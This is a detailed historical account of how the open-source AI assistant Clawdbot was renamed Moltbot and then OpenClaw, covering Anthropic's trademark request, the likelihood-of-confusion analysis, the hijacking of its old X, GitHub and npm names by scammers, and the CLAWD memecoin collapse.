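Steinberger soon decided that CLAWDIS was awkward to say, a fault he also found with PSPDFKit and later with Moltbot. As more people arrived, he discussed the name with Clawd again. He then got the web address clawd.bot, which was short and catchy, and he loved it. Dropping the dot gave him the software's new name, Clawdbot. He told Fridman that he hadn't expected the project to become so big.

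Willison dates the README change to 4 January 2026. If Steinberger had the address before he edited the file, as he seems to remember, that would explain why some chronologies put Clawdbot two days earlier.

Renaming the project introduced errors into its lore page. Someone had already replaced "Warelay" with "Clawdis" in a December version, a copy of which survives with a CLAWDIS release. The name was replaced again in January, and by 9 January the Clawdbot documentation explained it as "CLAWDBOT = CLAW + TARDIS", although the new name no longer referred to the TARDIS. The Moltbot lore page changed the explanation to "MOLT + BOT", but the OpenClaw credits page reads "OpenClaw = CLAW + TARDIS".

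Clawdbot (2026), a line-by-line history of the page, shows a partial correction on 15 January. The name Warelay was restored to the opening, and 27 minutes later a new sentence explained that the software had "for a brief moment" had a different name, but everyone liked Clawdbot more. The software had used that other name for 32 days and had been called Clawdbot for 11. In his own account, Steinberger mentions no vote or survey, only that he liked a web address and had a conversation with his assistant.

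The new name sounded the same as "Claude bot", a natural name for a bot that ran on Claude. The podcast's human transcriber confused the two in the published text, writing "Claude" for the lobster, "Claude's" for CLAWDIS, and "ClaudeBot" for the address Steinberger loved.

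## Why Anthropic asked for a new name

Anthropic asked Steinberger to rename Clawdbot because the name sounded like Claude, its trademark for its AI models. It made the request by email in late January 2026, when the project was growing faster than ever. TechCrunch's *OpenClaw's AI assistants are now building their own social network* reports that Anthropic declined to comment when the project took its final name. The contents of the emails are therefore known mainly from Steinberger and his project, who summarized them without quoting them.

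### Two emails

Steinberger gave his fullest account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in February. He said an Anthropic employee first emailed him just as the project took off. The employee was very friendly but said he had to change the name quickly. Steinberger gave Anthropic credit for starting this way rather than with a lawyer's letter.

Steinberger asked for two days because he needed the new name in many places at once, including X, GitHub, npm, several web addresses and the Docker registry, which distributes programs packaged with everything they need to run. Most good web addresses already have owners, so he also had to buy some. He didn't say whether Anthropic agreed to the two days. He went two nights without sleep and still had no name he liked when a second email arrived. It was also friendly, but it said the lawyers were getting uneasy. He gave up looking and took Moltbot, the name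 he already had a set of web addresses for.

Dropping the "d" to make "Clawbot" was "not allowed" either, according to Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”*, a blog post by the trademark lawyer Xavier Morales. Morales presents the quoted words as the answer Steinberger got when he asked, but they could also be Steinberger's own reply to someone who suggested the name. Anthropic doesn't seem to have objected to the word "claw" itself, since the final name, OpenClaw, contains it, but "Clawbot" is hard to tell from "Clawdbot" when said quickly.

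The project's own history, on the Moltbot lore page, gives a much shorter timeline. It says Anthropic's email arrived at 5am on 27 January and Steinberger had made his decision by 6:14am. If this was the first he heard of the problem, he took at most 74 minutes to decide, which is inconsistent with two sleepless nights.

The two accounts are consistent if the 5am email was the second one. Neither source confirms this, but an interview from the day of the rename supports it. Steinberger told the hosts of TBPN, a live technology talk show, that Anthropic's timeline had been "a bit rough" and that he then came under additional pressure and decided to change the name at once. He gave the same order of events in the Fridman interview, and on TBPN he was speaking within hours of the rename, when he was unlikely to have confused one email with two. He also already had web addresses for Moltbot when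 he gave in, so he must have started looking before that morning. The lore page is a comic history, and its author may have left out the first email.

Anthropic's first email probably arrived on 24 or 25 January. Counting back two sleepless nights from the morning of 27 January gives 25 January. Morales writes that three days before the rename, Steinberger said on a podcast that he considered the name "legally viable". This was probably the GitHub interview of 24 January, and he is unlikely to have said it if Anthropic had already written to him. If GitHub recorded the interview some days before releasing it, the email could have arrived a little earlier.

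The times on the lore page are most likely Vienna time. Steinberger told TBPN's hosts that it was 11pm where he was, and their show normally ends at 2pm Pacific time, which is 11pm in Vienna. When it was 5am in Vienna, where he received the email, it was 8pm on Monday in San Francisco, a plausible time to send an urgent email. If the page used San Francisco time, someone at Anthropic wrote the email before dawn or from another office.

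### "Forced" and "really nice"

Steinberger described the request in quite different ways, sometimes on the same day. On 27 January he wrote on X that Anthropic had forced him to rename the account and that it wasn't his decision. He addressed the post to "Crypto folks", people who traded cryptocurrency tokens linked to the project and had been flooding his notifications. The Hans India's *Clawdbot Rebrands as Moltbot After Anthropic Trademark Dispute* includes that opening, which many other quotations omit. The article's quotation continues with a milder statement that Anthropic "asked us to change our name", which probably comes from a separate post.

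That night he said on TBPN that Anthropic had been "really nice" and had sent "someone internally" instead of its lawyers. This is consistent with the post on X. Anthropic was pleasant about the request, but he didn't feel free to refuse it. News reports from the time tend to emphasize one side or the other. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* says he changed the name at Anthropic's request, while Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot* (2026) uses the stronger word "forced" in its headline, although the article mentions only an email and trademark concerns.

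The lawyers' role is less clear. The lore page mentions a "polite email" without naming the sender. In the OpenClaw announcement, three days after the TBPN interview, Steinberger wrote that Anthropic's legal team had "politely asked us to reconsider", adding, "Fair enough." The second email may explain the difference. If an employee wrote to him on the lawyers' behalf, he could describe the request as coming from either. Or the legal team may have contacted him directly after the rename, when he had to give up the old web addresses.

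Some news outlets described Anthropic's request in harsher terms. In February, The Information attributed both name changes to "legal threats from Anthropic", without giving a source. It was wrong about the change to OpenClaw, which TechCrunch says Anthropic didn't prompt. The profile in Fortune (2026) reports a "very high-profile disagreement" over the original name.

Steinberger later used The Information's phrase. In April, someone on X told him he should have gone to work for Anthropic, and he replied, "One welcomed me, one sent legal threats." AI News' *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026) reports the exchange. By then he worked for OpenAI and was also quarreling with Anthropic over its decision to stop subscribers from using their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw from 4 April. The change raised some users' costs as much as fiftyfold, according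 to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

The January and February accounts are more useful because they are earlier and include an employee, two emails and uneasy lawyers. Steinberger may have been too generous to Anthropic in them, since his favorite model for the assistant at the time was its Claude Opus. But the April remark adds no new event. A company that says its lawyers are uneasy is hinting at legal action, however friendly the email, and he may have called this a threat only once he was angry.

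### What Anthropic had registered

A trademark registration covers a name or image for particular goods or services. On 4 March 2024, Anthropic applied to register the word CLAUDE for online services and for downloadable software. The US Patent and Trademark Office registered it for online services on 7 October 2025, according to *CLAUDE Trademark*, a copy of the register entry. A second entry, also titled *CLAUDE Trademark*, shows that the office registered it for downloadable software on 23 December 2025, 12 days before the name Clawdbot appeared in the README. Both entries list software that uses AI to write, summarize, answer questions about documents and simulate natural conversation.

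The late dates don't help Steinberger much. In the United States, a company gains rights in a name by using it, and a registration's priority dates from the application. Anthropic therefore had priority over him from March 2024 at the latest. Morales says the company filed for CLAUDE on 10 February 2023, but that date matches neither of these applications, so he may mean another one.

Anthropic also applied to trademark an image. *Serial #99551820 Trademark* gives the filing date as 17 December 2025 and lists the goods as software that plans, writes and tests computer code. Two days later the company filed an application in Britain for the same goods, which the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/002* (2026) published on 9 January. The US trademark office published its application on 19 May 2026 so that others could object, and it was still pending in mid-2026.

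The image may well be Clawd, the pixel mascot of Claude Code. The written entries don't describe it, but the goods and the dates fit. Anthropic says it first used the image anywhere on 20 June 2024 and commercially on 29 September 2025. The second date is eight days before Stark called the mascot a recent addition in a blog post. Business Insider may have taken its June 2024 date for the mascot from the first.

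These filings don't show, however, that Anthropic owns a trademark in the name Clawd. An application for an image protects how something looks, and neither CLAUDE registration includes the spelling "Clawd". The same register copy lists 34 trademarks for Anthropic, and one of the others might cover the word. But Anthropic could object to Clawdbot based on CLAUDE alone.

The image filing was probably not a response to Steinberger's lobster either. Clawd and CLAWDIS existed by 17 December, but the repository had only about 100 stars when it began to grow in January. Anthropic had a simpler reason to file, since it had started using its own image commercially less than three months earlier.

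In the January podcast, Steinberger said that he had looked and found "no trademark for this". This was probably true, since a search for the exact word "Clawdbot" would have found nothing. But US law also protects a trademark against similar names. Morales, whose firm sells trademark searches, says that a professional would have looked for names that sound alike and found Claude at once. Steinberger already knew about Claude, though, because his assistant's name was a pun on it, so his main mistake was misjudging how different a name has to be.

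### Would people have confused the names?

The legal test is likelihood of confusion, meaning whether buyers would probably think that two products come from the same company or from connected companies. People rarely see two names side by side, so it isn't enough that they could tell the names apart in a direct comparison. The test depends on what someone who has heard of Claude would assume when they later hear of Clawdbot elsewhere.

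The Patent and Trademark Office applies this test when it decides whether to register a name, and has used the test against Anthropic too. It initially refused to register "Claude Mythos" because of a likely conflict with an existing registration, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Get 'Claude Mythos' TMs Yet, USPTO Says*. The conflict was presumably with someone else's "Mythos" registration, since Anthropic owns CLAUDE.

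Courts use the test when a trademark owner sues. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, set out eight factors in *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979), a dispute between the makers of Slickcraft and Sleekcraft boats. Judges weigh the factors together, so neither side has to win on all of them. No court ruled on Clawdbot, but five factors matter most for it: the similarity of the names, how closely the products are related, the strength of the older trademark, the newcomer's intent and any evidence of actual confusion.

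Anthropic's case was strongest on similarity. "Clawd" and "Claude" sound the same, and the different spelling does little to distinguish them when people hear the name in videos, on podcasts or from friends. Morales cites decisions in which the trademark office's appeal board found SEYCOS too close to SEIKO for watches, and CRESCO too close to KRESSCO. The board decides on registration and cannot order anyone to stop using a name, but it compares names much as a court does. The ending "bot" wouldn't have made much difference, because it only describes the product.

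Steinberger's pun worked because he kept the sound of "Claude." That weakened an otherwise reasonable argument he could have made, that the names look different and mean different things. Claude is a man's first name, while Clawdbot suggests a lobster, which also appeared in the project's pictures. Many users also first saw the name in writing, on GitHub or X, and had to type it to install the software.

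The products were also similar. Clawdbot was downloadable software that used an AI model to hold conversations and carry out tasks, which mostly matches the description in Anthropic's December registration. The Information compared OpenClaw with Cowork, Anthropic's own agent, and found that the main difference was access: Cowork could access only the folders a user chose, while OpenClaw could access the whole computer.

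Someone who installs a program that sounds like "Claude bot", then pays for Claude to run it, has good reason to think that one company made both. People can connect two products even if they don't compete. In Steinberger's favor, Clawdbot was more like an accessory than a competitor, since it was free, it had no model of its own, and many people paid Anthropic to run it on Claude. The name was also misleading because Steinberger wanted the software to work with every model, including OpenAI's.

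The strength of a trademark depends on how unusual the name is for that kind of product and how well people know it. Claude is an ordinary first name, but it doesn't describe software, and by January 2026 most programmers who used AI would have associated it with Anthropic. Steinberger's best reply was that nobody can own a first name for every purpose. Morales goes too far the other way when he argues that a common name gives Anthropic especially broad protection. His list of risky words includes "cloud", which computing companies have used for their services for years. But Steinberger was using a name that sounded like Claude for an AI assistant, the kind of product for which Claude was most distinctive.

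To judge intent, a court would ask whether Steinberger had tried to benefit from Anthropic's reputation. His own announcement described Clawd as a pun on "Claude", so he couldn't have said that the likeness was accidental. But he had named his private assistant first, had nothing to sell and didn't expect the project to become so big, so he had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. Good faith would have helped him, but it wouldn't have settled the case. The maker of Sleekcraft boats hadn't known about Slickcraft when he chose his name, and the court still found confusion likely.

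The joke in the name was not a complete defense. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled on Bad Spaniels, a dog toy that parodied a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. It held that a parody gets no special exemption from trademark law when a company uses it as a brand for its own product, though the humor can still be a reason buyers wouldn't be confused. Clawdbot was also the name of a product, and its joke depended on spelling, which made it easy to miss when someone said the name aloud.

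There is little evidence that anyone actually thought Anthropic had made the software, which is the kind of confusion that matters legally. TBPN's hosts told Steinberger that it was obvious when people talked about "Claude bot", and Fridman opened his podcast by explaining which of the two names had a W. These examples and the transcripts that mixed up the spellings show only that listeners could confuse the words. Press reports regularly named Steinberger as the software's creator.

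Anthropic could have replied that it didn't have to wait for such mistakes. The software had been called Clawdbot for only about three weeks, and had been famous for much less time. Its early users were mostly programmers, who followed technical instructions and could see on GitHub whose project it was. But by the day of the rename, one of TBPN's hosts was seeing Instagram users who didn't usually follow technology buying Mac minis to run it. These buyers were less likely to know which company made which product.

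Anthropic would probably have had the better case, because the names sounded identical, the products did similar things and Steinberger had intended the resemblance. He could have argued in court that there was little evidence of actual confusion, but a lawsuit would have taken far more of his time than changing the name, and the project was free and something he wanted to have fun with.

### Whether the request was fair

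Many developers objected less to the legal argument than to how Anthropic treated someone who was helping its business. Clawdbot made Claude more useful and gave people a reason to pay for it, and critics in the debate Morales describes pointed out that it didn't pretend to come from Anthropic. The Cynical Nerd argued in *A Brief History of a Very Inconvenient Lobster* that the project had got people to use language models outside polished demonstrations for businesses, which is exactly what the AI industry says it wants. Steinberger told TBPN that Opus was his favorite model, and he also saw the irony in Anthropic being the company that asked him for a new name.

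The request also came soon after another dispute. On 9 January, Anthropic had blocked outside tools that accessed its models by posing as Claude Code. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the company's recent moves "customer hostile". His complaint, as Morales reports it, was about access, not the name, but some developers saw both the block and the request for a new name as attempts by Anthropic to control what others built around Claude.

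Anthropic's defenders usually argue that a trademark owner has to act. If several AI products had names that sounded like Claude, people would stop associating the sound with one company, and a court would treat the trademark as weaker. An owner who knows about a similar name and does nothing for too long can also lose the right to object to it. Morales thinks Anthropic had no choice once the project had 60,000 stars. That is somewhat overstated, because an owner can ignore many small or harmless uses without losing a trademark. Anthropic could safely have ignored Clawdbot when it had 100 stars. By late January it was one of the best-known AI agents, and a court would have found it hard to believe that Anthropic hadn't noticed it.

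Anthropic could have given Steinberger permission to keep the name. Its published trademark guidelines allow for this, but they forbid uses that wrongly suggest a connection with the company or could damage its reputation. Under US law, a company that licenses its trademark is also expected to check the quality of the products that carry it. Anthropic would have had to take some responsibility for software that could run any command on a user's computer and that Steinberger himself described as unfinished. Users were already exposing its server to the internet, and soon after the rename 404 Media reported that a hacker had shown how easily the software could be compromised. No source says that security prompted the request, but it was a good reason not to offer a license.

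He could still say that the software worked with Claude, because trademark law generally lets people use a name to refer to the actual product. A neutral name also better suited software that ran on any company's models. TBPN's hosts told him the project would benefit from its own brand, and he agreed that it would be fine.

Some critics thought Anthropic was within its rights but had made a poor business decision. The blog CTO4AI credited the company with not sending a lawyer's letter, but still called it the loser of the affair because Steinberger went to OpenAI. His April remark suggests that he still resented the request, but it doesn't show that he chose OpenAI because of it.

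The criticism about speed is more convincing. Steinberger accepted that he had to change the name and asked only for time to do it properly. Anthropic had a reason to hurry, because the star count roughly tripled in the days before the rename, and everyone who joined learned the old name. But that growth also made the change riskier for Steinberger, because the project's accounts were now worth stealing and he had to give up their names while thousands of people were watching.

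## The change to Moltbot and the loss of the old accounts

Early on the morning of 27 January 2026, Steinberger gave in to Anthropic's second email and renamed the project Moltbot. While he was changing its accounts, strangers took its old handle on X, his personal username on GitHub and a package name he needed on npm, the registry from which people install the software.

### Choosing Moltbot

There are two accounts of how Steinberger arrived at the name Moltbot. According to the Moltbot lore page, which an archive copied the same day, the community gathered in Discord at 5am and proposed hundreds of names, including Shelldon, Pinchy, Crusty, Lobstar, Scuttlebot and Thermidor, after the French dish of lobster in a creamy sauce. Moltbot won because lobsters molt to grow, and the project was growing. Steinberger gave a short version of this story three days later in the OpenClaw announcement,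 calling the session a "chaotic 5am Discord brainstorm".

When he told the story on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he left out the brainstorm. The only reason he gave for choosing the name was that he already had the web addresses. He wasn't really happy with the name but thought it would be fine.

The accounts differ less than they seem to. The lore page also says Steinberger made the decision himself, at 6:14am, with the words "fuck it, let's go with moltbot", and he swore in the same way when he described the moment to Fridman. It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* calls the session a vote, but neither Steinberger nor the lore page mentions a ballot or a count. Most likely, people on Discord suggested names and he picked one he could use. It's unclear whether they suggested Moltbot or he already had it on his list. The web addresses suggest he already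 had it, though he could have bought an address or two during the session.

In its announcement of the name on X, as Briefly quotes it, the project wrote that "Molt" fit perfectly because "it's what lobsters do to grow". So nobody invented this explanation later for the lore page, though Steinberger could have noticed the meaning only after choosing the name.

X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number. The links in Sourav Rudra's It's FOSS article therefore show that the announcement was posted at about 9:01am in Vienna, less than three hours after the decision. The lore page's time of 6:14am can't be San Francisco time, because that would be 3:14pm in Vienna, six hours after the announcement.

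The assistant, Clawd, became Molty the same day. Business Today reported the new name along with Steinberger's line for the change, "New shell, same lobster soul". The line was fair, because the assistant kept its memory and persona file. According to the archived copy of the lore page, Molty's folder was still called "clawd" but would "soon" be "molt".

### Names that had to change together

An open-source project takes a risk when it changes its name and gives up the old ones. People use those names to find and install the program, and anyone can claim most of them once they are released.

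| Name | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|
| X handle | Post to people who think they are reading the project's own news |
| GitHub account | Publish altered code under a name that programmers trust |
| npm package | Send a different program to everyone who types the install command |
| Docker image | Do the same to people who run the software in a container |
| Web address | Put up a copy of the project's site with a harmful download |

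The code and documentation had to change too. Nobody could steal them, but instructions that still contained an old name could send readers to whoever now owned that name. According to Willison's record, the README's title changed only that evening, more than ten hours after the announcement. Steinberger also had to rename ClawdHub, the project's site for add-ons. He found people to help, but one of them collapsed and slept, and they never finished.

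Fridman suggested that a change like this had to be "atomic". Programmers use the word for an operation that happens completely or not at all, so nobody can find it half done. A bank transfer should be atomic because money must never leave one account without reaching the other. X, GitHub, npm and the sellers of web addresses are separate services, so Steinberger had to go through them one by one. He told Fridman that he had "failed very hard" at making the change atomic.

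Even on a single service, changing names could leave the old handle unclaimed. Steinberger wanted to rename the X account to @moltbot and keep its followers. He also wanted to keep @clawdbot so that nobody else could use it. Two accounts can't have the same handle, so he had to rename the main account first and then give @clawdbot to a spare account. Between the two steps, the handle belonged to no one. X could have protected it by reserving released handles for their former owners for a while, and Steinberger was surprised to find that none of the services he used did this.

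### X, GitHub and npm

For the X rename, he opened two browser windows, one with the main account and one with the empty spare. He pressed the button in the first window, then moved the mouse to the second and pressed the button there. He estimated that this took five seconds, and in that time someone else claimed @clawdbot. According to the lore page, automated bots took the name "within SECONDS". That is plausible, because a script can check a name many times a minute and claim it as soon as it is free, while a person would have had to guess the exact moment.

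The new owner immediately posted a cryptocurrency wallet address, according to the lore page. Steinberger told Fridman that the account also promoted new tokens and spread malware. The main account had kept its followers when it moved to @moltbot, but every older post or article that mentioned @clawdbot now led to the thief's account.

The lore page, It's FOSS and Steinberger's description of the two windows all indicate that crypto sellers took the old handle, but some reports name the wrong one. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*, a summary of a Business Insider interview, says they briefly took the Moltbot handle. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* says they took the renamed project's X account. Steinberger's post that day may have caused the mix-up, since he wrote that crypto promoters had "snatched" the "X rename", which could mean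 either name.

Steinberger then moved on to GitHub, which has both personal accounts and organizations that several people can share to run a project. He found the page for renaming them confusing and accidentally renamed his personal account, steipete. It's FOSS reports that he was in a panic over the X handle, which would explain the mistake. He told Fridman that he noticed it after about 30 seconds and that someone had taken the old username by then.

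The lore page gives the time as "within minutes". Both figures are estimates, and the difference doesn't matter much, because bots were evidently watching Steinberger's own username as well as the project's. He had used the name for years, so programmers would have trusted code under it. He says the new owner used it to spread malware. IBTimes UK's *Moltbot Is Here* adds that fraudsters used his identity to launch digital currencies.

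At about 9:59am in Vienna, going by the time in the link Rudra gives, Steinberger asked on X whether anyone from GitHub could help him get his account back. Later that day he wrote that GitHub had fixed the problem, which had affected his personal account but not the organization. The project's code therefore stayed under his control. However, an article on the crypto exchange MEXC's site reports that opportunists had seized the organization's GitHub name, and Protos writes that he had lost his repository.

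The third loss was on npm. Steinberger said that uploading the package took about a minute, and someone else published a package under the name before his upload finished. He had reserved an account there but not what he called the root package. An npm account protects only names that begin with its own, such as "@moltbot/something". The plain one-word name, which users would naturally type, goes to whoever publishes it first. He was presumably uploading the project under its new name, so the thief took a name he had never owned, unlike the X handle and the GitHub username.

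Losing the npm package name was potentially more dangerous than losing the X or GitHub account, because installing a fake package runs a stranger's program, while a visitor to a fake X account still has to fall for a post. Users also expected this software to ask for access to their files, messages and passwords. Steinberger mentioned malware on the X and GitHub accounts but didn't say what the npm thief published, and the lore page doesn't mention npm.

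By Steinberger's account, he lost the names one after another and for different reasons: he was too slow on X, misclicked on GitHub and had not reserved the name on npm. His announcement and his plea for help with GitHub were also almost an hour apart. This conflicts with a popular short version in which scammers seized the X and GitHub names together during a single gap of about ten seconds. Ten seconds may be a rough figure for the gap on X alone, which later writers applied to both.

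Steinberger got the accounts back because he had friends at X and GitHub who, he said, "moved heaven and earth" for him. The lore page also mentions a call for help to a senior vice president at GitHub. GitHub needed a few hours because renames on this scale are rare and its staff ran into bugs in their own system. X took about a day to return the old handle and forward it to the new one. The npm name was harder to recover because a different team handles it, and Steinberger didn't say how long that took. A less well-known developer would have had to use the ordinary support forms while the thieves kept posting.

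Recovering the names didn't end the impersonation. While Steinberger waited for X, he told people that the real account was @moltbot and not "any of the 20 scam variations of it". Scammers had also made GitHub profiles for a nonexistent "Head of Engineering at Clawdbot" to advertise tokens. On 29 January, the security company Malwarebytes reported in *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) that it had found web addresses closely resembling the project's and a copy of its repository passed off as Steinberger's work.

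The code in that copy was clean, but Malwarebytes thought that someone was preparing a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker harms users through software they already trust. People would install the harmless copy and later accept an update containing malware. The rename made this easier because even careful users could no longer be sure which name was right.

### The CLAWD token

The thieves reacted so fast because speculators who traded memecoins had been following the project for some time. Memecoins are cryptocurrency tokens that people buy because of a joke or a trend, usually hoping to resell them for more. Anyone can create one in a few minutes, name it after a person or a project, and sell it without asking permission.

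ForkLog, a crypto news site, describes Bags as a platform on Solana, a cryptocurrency network, for creating tokens linked to internet trends and software. In January 2026, open-source AI projects were a favorite subject for these tokens. In December 2025, Bags took in an average of about $640 a day in fees. ForkLog puts the fees for 16 January at more than $2 million. The Block, another news outlet, puts them at just over $100,000, which is still more than 150 times the December average.

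The prices of these tokens depended heavily on what the developer did. One of them, GAS, referred to Gas Town, a tool by the programmer Steve Yegge for running many coding agents at once. According to Whale Alert, which tracks cryptocurrency markets, GAS lost 98% of its value when Yegge publicly distanced himself from it and apologized, and other tokens on Bags fell too. People who already held a token therefore stood to gain a lot if the developer spoke well of it.

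This explains most of the pressure on Steinberger. People kept sending him tokens' identifying codes and urging him to claim the share of trading fees set aside for him. They presented this as help for the project, but buyers would have seen his taking the money as approval. He told Fridman that he was financially comfortable, didn't want the fees and thought these people were harming the project. Traders had done the same with VibeTunnel, his earlier tool, but on a much smaller scale.

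Someone turned up on the project's Discord server about every half hour to advertise a token, although the server had a rule against discussing finance and crypto. Steinberger's notifications on X became useless because he could hardly find the people who wanted to discuss the software. He called it the worst online harassment he had ever experienced.

On 27 January Steinberger wrote that he would "never do a coin", that any project listing him as an owner was a scam and that he would accept no fees. The best known of these tokens was CLAWD, named after the lobster. *Fake ‘ClawdBot’ AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash*, a news article reposted by MEXC, puts its early market value at around $16 million. Malwa (2026) gives the same figure in *Mentioning 'bitcoin' or crypto on AI agent OpenClaw's Discord*, written almost four weeks later for the established crypto news outlet CoinDesk, but may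 have taken it from the earlier reports. No source disputes the number.

The token had already lost half its peak value when Steinberger denied any involvement, so his denial probably completed a collapse that was already under way. According to the reposted article, he caused the crash, and the value fell from roughly $8 million to under $800,000 as soon as he issued the denial. Protos, which appears to have published its article on the day of the rename, dates the start of a major sell-off to the day before. It describes the price chart as a typical pump and dump, in which early holders talk up a token and then sell to the people who believed them.

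The $16 million figure is a market value, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, including those nobody bought at that price. If there are a billion tokens and someone buys ten dollars' worth at 1.6 cents each, the market value is $16 million, even though only ten dollars have changed hands at that price.

The amount holders can get for their tokens depends on how much money buyers have put in. Small tokens usually trade through a pool containing the token and an ordinary cryptocurrency. Buyers add currency and take out tokens. Sellers do the opposite, and each sale lowers the price for the next seller. In the simplest kind of pool, the two amounts multiplied together always give the same number.

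Solana Compass' *clawdbot (clawd) Coin Price*, an undated price page, lists a clawdbot token with a market value of $43,223 and $18,736 in its pool. This may not be the token that reached $16 million. In a simple pool, half of the $18,736 would be currency and the rest tokens. If everyone holding tokens outside the pool sold them all, they would get about $7,300 in total, around a sixth of the market value.

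The difference is much larger at a peak, because the currency in a simple pool grows only with the square root of the price. If this token's price rose 370-fold, the token would be worth $16 million, but the pool would hold only 19 times as much currency, or about $180,000. The real CLAWD token may have had a larger pool, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of what people lost.

Trading volume is also misleading, because it counts the same money again each time it changes hands. The MEXC article on the rename mentions a token with a market value of $8.48 million and more than $17 million in trades. These sums were modest for this market. Two weeks earlier, as Schwartz (2026) reported in Fortune, a token launched by former New York mayor Eric Adams had briefly reached $600 million before it crashed.

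People lost money on a token called CLAWD and had reason to be angry with someone. When Steinberger told "Crypto folks" that the rename wasn't his decision, he was presumably answering traders who had bought the token and had just learned that nothing in the project would still have that name.

### Close to deleting the project

Steinberger kept up a joking tone in public. According to the lore page, he watched the chaos and remarked "this is cinema", around the time his assistant was producing a series of failed self-portraits. He told Business Insider more plainly that everything that could have gone wrong that day had gone wrong.

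Steinberger told Fridman in February that he had been exhausted and close to crying. He had started the project for fun, but he had now spent days on names and ended up with one he disliked, and people who claimed to be helping him were making him miserable. He came close to deleting it all, thinking, "I did show you the future, you build it."

Malwa connects this mainly with the scammers. Roytburg puts more weight on exhaustion, since Steinberger was managing a sudden success while acting as his own legal and security team. Steinberger's own account supports both explanations. He described the low point right after the three thefts, but he had already been sleeping badly for days, and security researchers were sending him more emails than he could answer.

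The software would have survived if the repository had been deleted, because thousands of people had copies and the license allowed any of them to publish it again. But they would have had to agree on a new place to host it while scammers were already offering fake ones, and the open pull requests and discussions on GitHub would have been lost.

Steinberger decided not to delete the project because contributors had put time into it and had plans for it, and deleting it didn't feel right to him. He went back to work and prepared a test version under the new name, but found he couldn't accept Moltbot.

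## The change to OpenClaw

Steinberger gave up the name Moltbot after less than three days because he didn't like it. TechCrunch reported on 30 January that Anthropic hadn't prompted this change. In his announcement, he wrote that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue", which had also been his complaint about CLAWDIS. In an X post included in IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*, he wrote, "Some folks said Molt was growing on them," but said it never grew on him.

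Some accounts still attribute the change to Anthropic. *Agentic AI security*, a guide from the security company Tenable, calls it the "second trademark rebrand", and Fridman told his listeners that Anthropic had asked Steinberger to change the name to OpenClaw. Fridman was probably shortening the story, because Steinberger then told it in full and mentioned no objection to Moltbot. Anthropic did play an indirect part, since Steinberger had picked Moltbot under pressure from Anthropic's second email and would probably have chosen another name if he'd had more time.

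He told Fridman that he first came close to choosing a different name, which he still refused to reveal in case someone made a token out of it. He slept on it once more and then thought of OpenClaw. By his account, this was two nights after the Moltbot rename, which puts it on 29 January. An Austrian trademark application for OPENCLAW has the same date, so he had settled on the name by then. The README changed at 3:15 the next morning, Vienna time. If these dates are right, he did all the preparation in one day and night, with Codex rewriting the code while he dealt with the names.

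According to the OpenClaw announcement, "Open" means that the software is open source, open to everyone and run with its community, and "Claw" refers to the lobster. The release that came with the new name added support for Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, two models from Chinese companies, so a pun on Claude would have suited the software even less than before.

### A rename planned in secret

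Steinberger had searched for trademarks himself before the name Clawdbot caused trouble, but he missed the problem with Claude. He told TechCrunch that he got someone to help with the research for OpenClaw, and he announced that the searches had found no conflicts. Such a result makes an objection less likely but doesn't rule one out, and the searches were probably quick because he had little time.

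He also seems to have applied to register the name. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010* (2026) lists an application for OPENCLAW by a company called Amantus Machina GmbH, covering virtual assistants and software that turns ordinary language into computer commands. The company filed it on 13 February but claimed the date of its Austrian application, 29 January. Trademark treaties allow this for six months, so the company's application would take priority over any filed in Britain after the launch. The office also published an application from the company, with the same two dates, for CLAWHUB, the new name of the add-on site ClawdHub. Neither entry names Steinberger, but hardly anyone outside his team knew the name OpenClaw on 29 January, so the company almost certainly belonged to him or acted for him.

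Other people applied for related names. On 5 February, Di Wang applied to register CLAWBOT as a US trademark for online AI services, according to GleanMark's *CLAWBOT Trademark*. Steinberger had reported a week earlier that this name was "not allowed".

He also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether the name OpenClaw was all right. Steinberger didn't think OpenAI could claim the word "Open", which many free programs use in their names to show that they are open source. But when he described the call, he mentioned the web address as well as the name, and OpenClaw.ai begins with "Open" and ends with "ai", as OpenAI does. He had learned of Anthropic's objection to Clawdbot only after that name was famous. By calling Altman, he could settle the same question with OpenAI before the new name was public, and OpenAI would find it hard to object later to a name it had agreed to.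 Steinberger joined OpenAI about two weeks after the launch, but in the interview he described the call only as a precaution.

Steinberger had chosen the name Moltbot on 27 January because he already had web addresses for it. For OpenClaw, he chose the name first and then bought the addresses, except the .com. He said they cost quite a bit of money.

The handle on X was harder to get. Somebody had registered @openclaw and left it unused since 2016. Steinberger paid $10,000 for a business account, which let him claim the dormant handle. During the previous rename, he had lost @clawdbot in the seconds between two clicks, but this time X's staff helped him from the start. The business account also came with a gold checkmark, but scammers could get one too, so it didn't reliably distinguish the project's account from the many imitations. According to the OpenClaw lore page, accounts with business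 verification were soon promoting a fake token.

The rest of the plan was meant to keep the new name secret. People had proposed names for the first rename in a Discord chat that speculators visited every half hour and where anyone could have read them. This time Steinberger worked with a few contributors in what he called his war room. They listed every name they needed to register, including some they wanted only to keep others from taking them. Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw alone made 15 names to look after across X, GitHub, npm, Docker and the web.

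Steinberger kept reloading X to see whether anyone had mentioned OpenClaw. He also created a few decoy names. He didn't explain how they worked, but someone who saw the project register several names at once wouldn't have known which one to steal. The planning took him about ten hours, which he thought absurd for what should have been the least important thing on his list.

Steinberger told TechCrunch that he had added "quite a few people" that week to the project's maintainers, who can approve changes to the code.

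### Ten hours of renaming by Codex

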